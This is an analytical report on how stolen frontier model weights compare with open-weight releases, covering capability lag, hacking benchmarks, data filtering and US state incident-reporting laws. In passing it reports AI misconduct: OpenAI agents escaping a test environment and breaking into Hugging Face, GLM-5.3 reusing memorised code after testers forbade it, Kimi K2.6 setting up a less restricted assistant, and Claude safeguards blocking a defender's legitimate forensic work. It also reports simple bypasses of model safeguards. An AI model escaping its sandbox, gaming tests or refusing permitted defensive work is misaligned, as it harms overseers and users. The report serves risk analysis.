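Their own framework gives a good reason to doubt it. They divide potential misusers into ordinary users, who change nothing and rely on tools made by others; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams that can fully retrain and adapt a model; and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer's own staff. As they acknowledge, the stronger groups can remove the restrictions for ordinary users, so the need for expertise limits who does the first conversion but has little effect on who uses the result.

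Computing power is a more serious limit, but how serious depends on how much text the harm requires. Someone who wants advice on growing a pathogen may need a few hundred pages of answers, which they could get in an afternoon from a rented server, or for perhaps a few dollars from a host, if the host doesn't intervene. Someone who wants thousands of copies of a model searching other people's networks for weaknesses around the clock has to pay for every hour of every copy, and for them Tse and colleagues' claim holds up well.

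Distillation also weakens the limit, because a group with enough chips can distil a large model into a small one that may run on a single chip. Distillers who hold the large model's weights can generate as much training material as they like, with no company watching for suspicious customers. Casper and colleagues include distillation among the changes known to weaken a model's safety behaviour, so the small model may not refuse requests that the large one refused.

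However, a criminal who settles for a small distilled copy or a heavily compressed one gets less than the largest model could give. A small model generally loses some ability, most likely on the hardest tasks, where a large model would have helped an expert most. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them grows with model size.

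The need for computing power seems to delay and limit misuse of the largest open models more than it restricts misuse to a few groups. It limits mass use most and occasional use least. The delay can be short, since NVIDIA's compressed version of K2.6 appeared two weeks after the company began hosting the model. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could extract from it, which is a safer basis for deciding whether to publish than the cost of a server.

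Their claim fits stolen models better. A thief who keeps the files secret needs money, chips and engineers in one organisation. Most groups able to steal a frontier model probably have these or can get them.

### Which version did the thief take?

A developer saves many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. How much work a thief has left depends on which checkpoint they take.

The most convenient checkpoint for a thief is the one that customers use, because the developer has finished training it and has often compressed it to make it cheaper to run. It has also been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a thief who wants to misuse it must first remove the refusals, using methods that people already apply to published models. The developer's filters run on its own servers and are not part of the stolen files.

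A thief who takes only the weights also lacks the programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks. This may not matter much. On Moonshot's own coding test, its K3 model scored 72.9 with the company's program and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. These are one developer's figures for one model, but they suggest that a thief could make do with a publicly available program.

A raw base model needs much more work. It has been through only the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. It has not been trained to refuse requests or to follow them, so it may answer a question with a list of similar questions. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The thief gets that knowledge but must still teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and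 reason through long problems.

A competent team could do a basic version of that training, since people outside the large companies do it with published base models. Matching the developer's finished product would take far more work and computing. The base model's files may also be larger than the finished model's. Moonshot began training K3 for 4-bit storage only after the base stage, and a trillion-parameter base model saved at 16 bits would occupy 2 TB until the thief compressed it.

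An internal version without refusals is the worst checkpoint to lose, in terms of misuse. Developers have good reason to make one, because they cannot learn what a model could do for a malicious user if it refuses to answer. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it to be harmful as a test before release. Tse and colleagues want every developer to run such a test before publishing a frontier model's weights.

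The test copy of an open-weight model adds little danger, because anyone can make something similar after the release. If a closed developer runs the same test, anyone who steals the resulting file won't need to remove the refusals, and may not need to train the model in a dangerous subject either. The developer should guard that file at least as closely as the product and, if it can, delete it when testing ends.

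A thief might instead take a model that is still in training. It would run, and it might already be better than any model on sale, but finishing its training would take the developer's training code and data, and probably thousands of chips.

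## How much more can a stolen model do than one anyone can download?

A thief who gets a stolen model running has an advantage only until somebody publishes weights that can do the same things. The time from the theft until then is the lead window. If an equally capable open-weight model already exists on the day of the theft, the lead window is zero, and the thief could have downloaded that model for free instead of risking a theft.

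The length of the window depends partly on the open-weight lag, which is how long after a closed model's launch an open-weight model matches it, and partly on when the theft happens. Suppose the lag is four months. A thief who copies the weights on launch day has a four-month lead. A thief who copies them three months before launch, when only the developer's own staff can use the model, gains those three months as well, so the lead lasts seven. As a formula:

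lead window = open-weight lag − months from launch to theft

A theft before launch counts as a negative number of months. If the result is below zero, the window is zero.

| When the thief copies the weights | Lead with a four-month lag | Lead with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before launch | 7 months | 10 months |
| On launch day | 4 months | 7 months |
| Three months after launch | 1 month | 4 months |
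| Eight months after launch | None | None |

Stealing a model three months before its release adds three months to the thief's lead over people using downloadable models. That is the same gain as if downloadable models trailed the best closed models by seven months instead of four. A developer that uses its models internally for a long time before selling them therefore has more to lose from theft than one would estimate from its launch dates.

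Setting up the stolen model also uses some of the time before downloadable models catch up. A group that needs six weeks to get an undocumented model working has used about a third of a four-month lead. Nobody knows on the day of the theft how long the lead will last, because it depends on what other companies publish later.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag as the time between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the same tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several difficult tests. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

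At the time, the strongest closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2. The 3.4-month lag measures how long before GLM-5.2 a closed model had reached the same score. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5 that week would have kept their lead until an open model matched it, which would take 3.4 months only if open developers kept catching up at the same pace.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. In October 2025 Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months and seven points, so on this measure open models had not been catching up. Casper and colleagues, citing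 estimates from 2024 and 2025, give a lag of 6 to 12 months.

The lag varies a good deal between models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was further behind than the average. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is above Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.5. With margins this wide, the lag of any one model is uncertain by months.

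The lag also depends on the user's computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A person with one such card may therefore wait longer than four months for a given ability. A stolen frontier model should still be compared with the largest open models, because anyone with the machines to run it can run those too.

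### The lag in hacking ability

General scores are a poor guide to any particular kind of harm. Hacking is the skill researchers have compared most often. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. Testers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A data analyst who knew little about security could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required about ten years' experience.

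GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had launched five months earlier.

UK AISI also tested the models on attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, the same as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Combining the two kinds of test, UK AISI estimated open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

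The range may make V4-Pro look slightly better than it is. On the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking even then, so its lag on that test must have exceeded seven months. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. A human attacker guiding the model could probably make up for poor planning more easily than for missing skill. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results can't show how either model would do against a well-guarded company.

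A separate estimate comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that used 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found open models about 5.7 months behind. It measured ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With these two figures, a lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability:

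ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, the best closed model should handle tasks about twice as long as the best open one can, such as three hours compared with an hour and a half. The ratio is 1.6 for a lag of four months and 2.3 for a lag of seven. These ratios hold only while task length grows at a steady rate.

A model can also do more if its user lets it work for longer. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as much text to work with, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If open models respond the same way, giving a downloaded model five times as much text might help a user more than stealing a model half a year newer. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, though, and some tasks may stay out of reach however long a model works.

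### When an average hides the dangerous part

A model can earn a respectable score and still completely lack one dangerous skill, as Kimi K3 did. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to running the attacker's own code on the target's computer.

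K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the 24 percent of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking as of June. But K3 completed 0 of 41 attacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the most capable closed models completed 20 on average. K3's score came entirely from the earlier stages, which are of limited use to a criminal who can't complete the attack.

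The same thing can happen in a broad index, where strong results in mathematics and coding can offset a poor result in building working attacks. When the two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, someone with a stolen copy of a leading closed model could have produced working browser attacks that no downloadable model had managed in these tests. Epoch's average of four months would not have shown this.

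The lag can also be smaller than average in some skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* mentions that DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, equalled Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then only weeks old, on many well-known tests of reasoning. A thief who wanted a model for mathematics would have gained very little by stealing Gemini 3 Pro.

The advantage in browser attacks did not last long. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, the model completed 50 attacks in 410 attempts, against 56 in 410 for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic had announced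 Mythos Preview in April, so a thief who stole it that day would have had this ability to themselves for four to five months.

Anthropic measured a success rate of about 14 percent for Mythos Preview, far below the 49 percent that UK AISI and CAISI found for leading closed models on the same benchmark. The institutes may have tested much stronger models than Mythos Preview, or they may have counted results or run the models differently. If their models were stronger, GLM-5.3 had caught up with April's best closed model but was still well behind July's.

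Two other measurements suggest a longer lag. Irregular, a security company, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released about eight months earlier, in December 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months before.

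| Who measured | What they tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average over many abilities | The best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| UK AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking tasks of varying length | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
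| Anthropic | Complete browser attacks | GLM-5.3 | 4 to 5 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Irregular | Multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 | About 8 months |

The last three rows describe the same model, but the lag nearly doubles depending on the test. About six months seems a fair central estimate for hacking in late 2026, but a thief who wants one particular ability could have a lead of almost any length.

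Tests that use known flaws may also make the lag look shorter than it is. In another test, on finding flaws planted in open-source programs, Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. The model kept reproducing such code even after testers had forbidden it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also rely on memorised code, but an open model usually comes out later than the closed model it matches, so its developer has had more time to collect public information about the flaws in the test. The open model may therefore match the older model's score while being worse at finding flaws nobody has described.

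None of these figures covers biology. UK AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities, and no comparable series of measurements tracks how far open models trail in the skills needed for a biological attack. The closest figure is from August 2025, when gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's best closed model scored only 1.2 points apart on one biology test.

### Does a short lag make stolen weights worthless?

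Banerjee doubts that another government would pay much for stolen weights, because openly released models are only four months behind. A buyer who can wait that long can download an equally good model for free, so it should pay no more for the stolen one than those four months are worth.

Nevo seems to contradict this. In 2024, Luisa Rodriguez asked him whether newer models limited the value of stolen weights. He agreed that they did for economic or strategic competition, but argued that a dangerous model stays dangerous after a better one appears.

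Banerjee asks how much better the stolen model is than one the buyer could download, while Nevo asks whether the stolen model remains dangerous. If the newer model Nevo has in mind is closed, the attacker can't use it, so it doesn't change what the attacker can do.

Suppose that in April a government steals a model that can design attacks on browsers, and in August a company publishes one that does it equally well. The stolen copy is as dangerous in September as it was in April, as Nevo says, at least until defenders have fixed the flaws it can use. But anyone can now do the same with the published model, so the theft no longer adds much to the danger, and the government couldn't sell its copy for much, as Banerjee says. The world is less safe in September than in April, mostly because of the publication.

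How much harm a thief can do before openly released models catch up depends on the kind of harm. For a state that wants its researchers to work faster, each month of exclusive access helps about as much as the last, so a four-month lag gives half the benefit of an eight-month one. An attacker who needs the model only once, for example to break into a particular company, gets the full benefit the first day the attack succeeds. Shortening the lag from eight months to four would barely reduce that danger. A short lag should therefore ease worries about competition much more than worries about misuse.

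A government can now download a model that trails the frontier by about four months on Epoch's general index, so stealing a frontier model on launch day gives it a lead of months. Nevo's suggestion that a theft might put an attacker years ahead was easier to believe in 2024, when open models were weaker. A lead of years would now be possible only if open developers stopped publishing, or if the thief used an unreleased model to speed up its own research and kept the lead it gained.

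Stolen weights can also contain company secrets. Banerjee points out that if a company trained the model on its internal documents, a thief could question the model about the company's research methods. An open-weight model that scores just as well on every test won't contain that information, so the information keeps its value after open models catch up.

### Hardening before release

Two models with the same general ability may differ greatly in how much they can help a criminal, because one developer may have removed dangerous knowledge and the other may not have. For developers that publish weights, UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates choosing the training data carefully and letting auditors with full access to the model measure the worst it could do as the two most important methods. Training a finished model to resist tampering works much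 less well, because attackers can undo it in minutes with a few dozen examples.

The case for choosing the training data rests largely on *Deep Ignorance*, a set of experiments published in August 2025 by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtering had several stages, with a fast check to clear most documents and a slower one to examine the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on biological-threat text, as an attacker might, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

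The filtered models withstood this much better than models with defences added after training. UK AISI puts the advantage at more than ten times, without a significant loss of performance in other areas. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, but an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, which takes the right material and enough computing power.

Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtering also discarded many harmless documents. Losing them would matter more to a company selling a model to biologists than it did in an experiment.

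The experiments have other limits. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or let them search for it, so filtering is a weaker defence against a person who already has the right documents. Filtering also seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic. Hacking is an especially awkward case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Casper and colleagues also cite an OpenAI study which found that the filtering OpenAI did for gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

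### Testing for the worst case

In the better-known half of that OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before anyone else could, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat, rewarding good answers and letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the result with other open and closed models.

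Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below the "High" level of danger in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* accurately reports that the release could add new biological capabilities, but leaves out how small OpenAI thought the addition was. OpenAI considered the results when it decided to release the model.

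The severity of the test depends on who runs it. OpenAI's staff know how to train models, so an ordinary criminal would be unlikely to do better soon. But a government might spend more, and anyone can apply a training method invented a year later to weights that are already public. OpenAI also set the danger level and ran the test itself, on a model it wanted to release. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests of this kind can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

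### Why a stolen model may be less hardened

A developer that never plans to publish a model's weights can skip filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data and instead use its service to control who gets access to that knowledge. This can be a sensible choice. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The model would presumably have been much less useful to them if Anthropic had kept everything about attacking software out of the training data.

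The joint test of Kimi K3 gives an idea of what a thief would get. To measure what the American closed models could do, UK AISI and CAISI ran them with the surrounding service's safeguards switched off. Under these conditions, the best of them completed 20 of the 41 browser attacks on average. Customers get the same models with the safeguards switched on, but a thief's copy would be much closer to the version the institutes tested.

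Published models are still not well protected against misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got past that by asking again. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and Irregular met no refusals in its thirteen attack scenarios. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but Irregular's result supports the Anthropic team's finding. So for hacking in 2026, a stolen model is more dangerous than a published one mainly because it is more capable.

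Biology may be different because filtering training data works better there. Suppose an open developer removes biological-threat material from its training data and a closed developer doesn't. The open model could match the closed one on a general index within four months and still know far less about pathogens. The lead window would then have closed on the general index, but for a group that wanted a biological weapon it would stay open until someone published a model with the missing knowledge. Analysts should therefore measure the window by the skill that the harm requires.

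### The exemption in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting the most powerful AI models they develop against theft and unauthorised access. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

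The exemption is based on marginal risk. If a better model is free, a thief gains little by stealing a worse one, and money spent on guarding it could do more good elsewhere. The Code drops the duty to guard a model once its lead window has closed and an open model has moved ahead. With a four-month lag, that could happen within about half a year of launch, while the developer is still selling the model. Most companies would keep guarding it for commercial reasons, and a signatory's stronger models would still be covered.

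The exemption is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which capabilities count. Kumari reports that on Anthropic's own test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 of 100 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, did so in none. If only that test counted, Opus 4.6 would be exempt. But Opus 4.6 may well be better than GLM-5.3 at something else, perhaps something that matters for biological weapons, and a thief could then use it for harm that GLM-5.3 doesn't make possible. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if a single downloadable model is better at every dangerous skill.

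The comparison also leaves out hardening, so a developer could claim the exemption by citing an open model whose makers had removed knowledge that the developer's own model still has. And it makes one company's duties depend on another's decisions. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3, it may have freed some signatories from the duty to protect their older models, including any that were better than GLM-5.3 at a skill nobody had tested.

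## Who finds out, and do defenders gain anything?

People can prepare for a more dangerous model only if they know somebody has it. A developer that publishes weights tells everyone at once, usually with a description of what the model can do, while a thief has good reason to keep the theft secret.

After a release, outsiders can test the model and warn others. Soon after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, Anthropic and NIST both reported on how well it could hack. Mindgard's test of Kimi K2.6 found behavior its developer may not have known about. CBS News reports that once the testers got around the model's restrictions, it kept producing dangerous material without further prompting. It would explain how to build a bomb but not how to plan a bombing. It then set up an assistant with fewer restrictions than it had itself.

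Mindgard told Moonshot about the weakness and had not heard back when CBS News published its story. Even a prompt reply would not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. But a company running K2.6 could read about the weakness and add its own filters.

### How long a theft can stay hidden

The SolarWinds intrusion gives some idea of how long skilled thieves can go unnoticed. In 2019 a group that Sella Nevo links to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the update system of SolarWinds, a company whose software many large organisations use. Some 18,000 of them installed an update containing a backdoor, a hidden way in. The intruders then targeted more than 200, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and NATO, and directed each break-in by hand. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said they had an estimated 14 months of undetected access. Five years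 later, outsiders still didn't fully know what they had taken, because governments classify such information and companies tend to play down their losses.

In most thefts, a developer that took 14 months to notice would find out after the thief's lead had ended. A four-month lead would have ended ten months earlier, and a ten-month lead four months earlier.

SolarWinds is only one case, and it is famous partly because the intrusion lasted so long. Weights might be easier to protect than emails, since a company can set an alarm for any transfer of a terabyte or more. But the SolarWinds intruders also sent out very large amounts of data, and an employee with permission to read the weights might not set off an alarm.

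In a more recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, by Saunders, gives a timeline based on Reuters' reporting. The first escape attempt came around 9 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had hacked it. OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

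So OpenAI took nine or ten days to notice, and by then the victim had already raised the alarm. A developer whose weights have been copied is unlikely to get such a warning. The original file is still there, no other company has lost anything, and the first outside sign may be an attack that investigators can't connect to a particular model. Banerjee's secret-phrase test would identify a stolen model, but the developer first has to find a copy it can query.

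### What developers must report

California and New York have both passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text of California's law, which was enacted in September 2025. The law counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Under that clause, a developer that discovers that a foreign government has copied its best model doesn't have to report the theft if it knows of nobody who has been hurt.

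The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a stolen model did that much damage by itself, the developer might therefore have to report it even if nobody was injured. The developer would apparently not have to report the same damage if human hackers had directed the model.

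New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines theft as California's law does, including the condition about injury.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| When a theft of weights is itself a reportable incident | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury |
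| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No |
| Yearly summary without names | From 2027 | From 2028 |

New York originally meant to require more. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the law that listed unauthorised access to weights among the events that could show a model might cause critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The legislature repealed that version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new version, notes that the 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. The new version does not require developers to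 report any more thefts than California's law does.

Both laws also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under a literal reading, this rule does little about theft, because a theft that has not yet led to harm isn't a critical safety incident. Officials might interpret the rule more broadly, and a sensible developer would report a theft to the police anyway.

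The public would learn very little about a theft. Neither law would oblige the developer to report it unless it led to an injury or to a catastrophe as the laws define it. If the developer did have to report it, the public could not obtain the report, and a later summary would leave out the company's name. Both laws also exclude from the summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. A bank would not learn from these reports that a criminal group held a model capable of breaking into its systems. The largest developers must publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, which they may redact, but people would not learn from it whether those protections had failed. The laws' ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not cover a company that said nothing about a theft.

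A developer has some reasons to keep a theft secret. An announcement could warn the thief that investigators were close, or show other attackers how the thief got in. The developer could avoid much of that harm by quietly warning the people most at risk, but these laws don't require it to.

Officials may learn more than the public. Both states can share reports with other parts of government, and Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* mentions a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly says Anthropic has agreed to notify the government of malicious activity. Laws that protect investors or personal data might also force a company to disclose a theft. Congress could still change the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would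 bar states from adding obligations in areas that include incident reporting. In November 2026, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones.

### The case that release helps defenders

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI. Microsoft closed the list at more than 270, and Anthropic was not among them.

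Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Open models let many teams look for weaknesses and fix them. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if a few companies control the strongest models, one failure affects many people.

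Many of the signatories gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and another signatory, CrowdStrike, sells companies protection against hackers. The argument's weakness is that publishing a model equips attackers as well as defenders. If a hostile state already has an equally good model, built or stolen, a release gives that state nothing and gives everyone else a chance to prepare. But a criminal group that had no such model gains as much from the release as the defenders do.

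The attack on Hugging Face is the best example for the letter's side. According to The SGNL (2026), Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and began the forensic work with open-source models, before OpenAI had connected the activity to its own testing. CBS News adds that the team had tried Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works) as an attack and blocked it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company had to use Chinese models, and that the Trump administration had made American developers limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Nvidia later launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organisations promise to share defensive tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

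The episode shows that safeguards can hinder a legitimate defender in an emergency, when there is no time to apply for an exemption. It doesn't show that defenders need open models as capable as the attacker's. According to The SGNL, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion first and then used the models to investigate it. A closed model without the restriction could have done the same job, but the suitable models Hugging Face could get at short notice were open.

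Open weights also allow some research that can't be done through a chat window. Researchers had to retrain the weights to test how easily tamper-resistance training can be undone and whether the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could relearn dangerous biology. Both results help developers who want to publish safer models. A closed developer could run such experiments on its own models or invite outsiders to do so, but it would choose the outsiders and might prevent them from publishing an embarrassing result.

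### Amodei's reply

Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's website. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely".

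Amodei sells closed models, so he too has a commercial interest. Neither he nor the letter gave data on hacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* sets out the usual reasons to expect attackers to gain more. An attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to guard every way in. AI tools also still make mistakes, so defenders hesitate to trust them with the systems attackers most want to reach. The paper cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

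Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly turn viruses that could cause a pandemic into weapons, using widely available materials. He argues that defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, and points to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

Comparing the work of defenders in the two fields shows where the time goes.

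| What defenders must do | A flaw in software | A new virus |
|---|---|---|
| Find the problem | They can search for it before anyone attacks | They often learn of it when people fall ill |
| Design a remedy | A programmer changes the code | Scientists design a vaccine or drug |
| Check that it works | Run tests on a computer | Run trials on people, which take months |
| Produce it | Copy a file | Build up factories and supplies |
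| Deliver it | Send an update | Give each person a dose |

A capable model can speed up the first two steps in either field. In software it can also help with testing, and the last two steps cost almost nothing, so a fix can follow a discovery within days. In biology most of the delay comes from trials, factories and clinics, where a better model helps much less. The United States authorised its first Covid vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccinating most adults took many more months, and large parts of the world waited longer.

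Software defenders also face delays. Hospitals and factories often run old machines that they can't easily update, and releasing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Some attackers may learn of a flaw before a fix exists. Nevo says China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence there to report vulnerabilities to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. He adds that a capable group could also break into the channels people use to report flaws. If models help thousands of volunteers find flaws faster than companies can fix them, attackers may benefit for a while.

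Amodei's argument is weakest on timing, because biological attackers are slow too. They still have to obtain materials, grow the virus and keep it alive, and he gives no figure for how long that would take with a model's help. But a slow attacker doesn't give defenders more time, because defenders can't make a vaccine for a new virus until they know which virus it is, and they may not know until it is spreading. The best answer to his worry is measures that work against many viruses and can be in place beforehand, such as masks, stockpiled drugs and checks on orders for custom-made DNA.

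The letter's argument is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology. Amodei wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, and to use the results to judge which side gains. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly companies will install an update or a country can vaccinate its people, so they can't determine on their own which side gains.

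### What defenders have after a theft

A developer whose model is stolen still has its own copy, which it can offer to defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could find weaknesses in important software. If somebody had stolen the model that month, those companies would have had the same tool as the thief, and ordinary criminals would not have had it. A developer can also put defenders ahead by giving them a newer model than the stolen one.

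After an open release, every defender has the model, but so does every attacker. A large software company with early access to the model could be better off after a theft than after an open release. A small hospital without early access would be less well equipped than the thief, although it benefits whenever a partner with access fixes software the hospital uses. The outcome for defenders therefore depends mostly on how much of the world's important software the partners maintain and how quickly everyone else installs their fixes.

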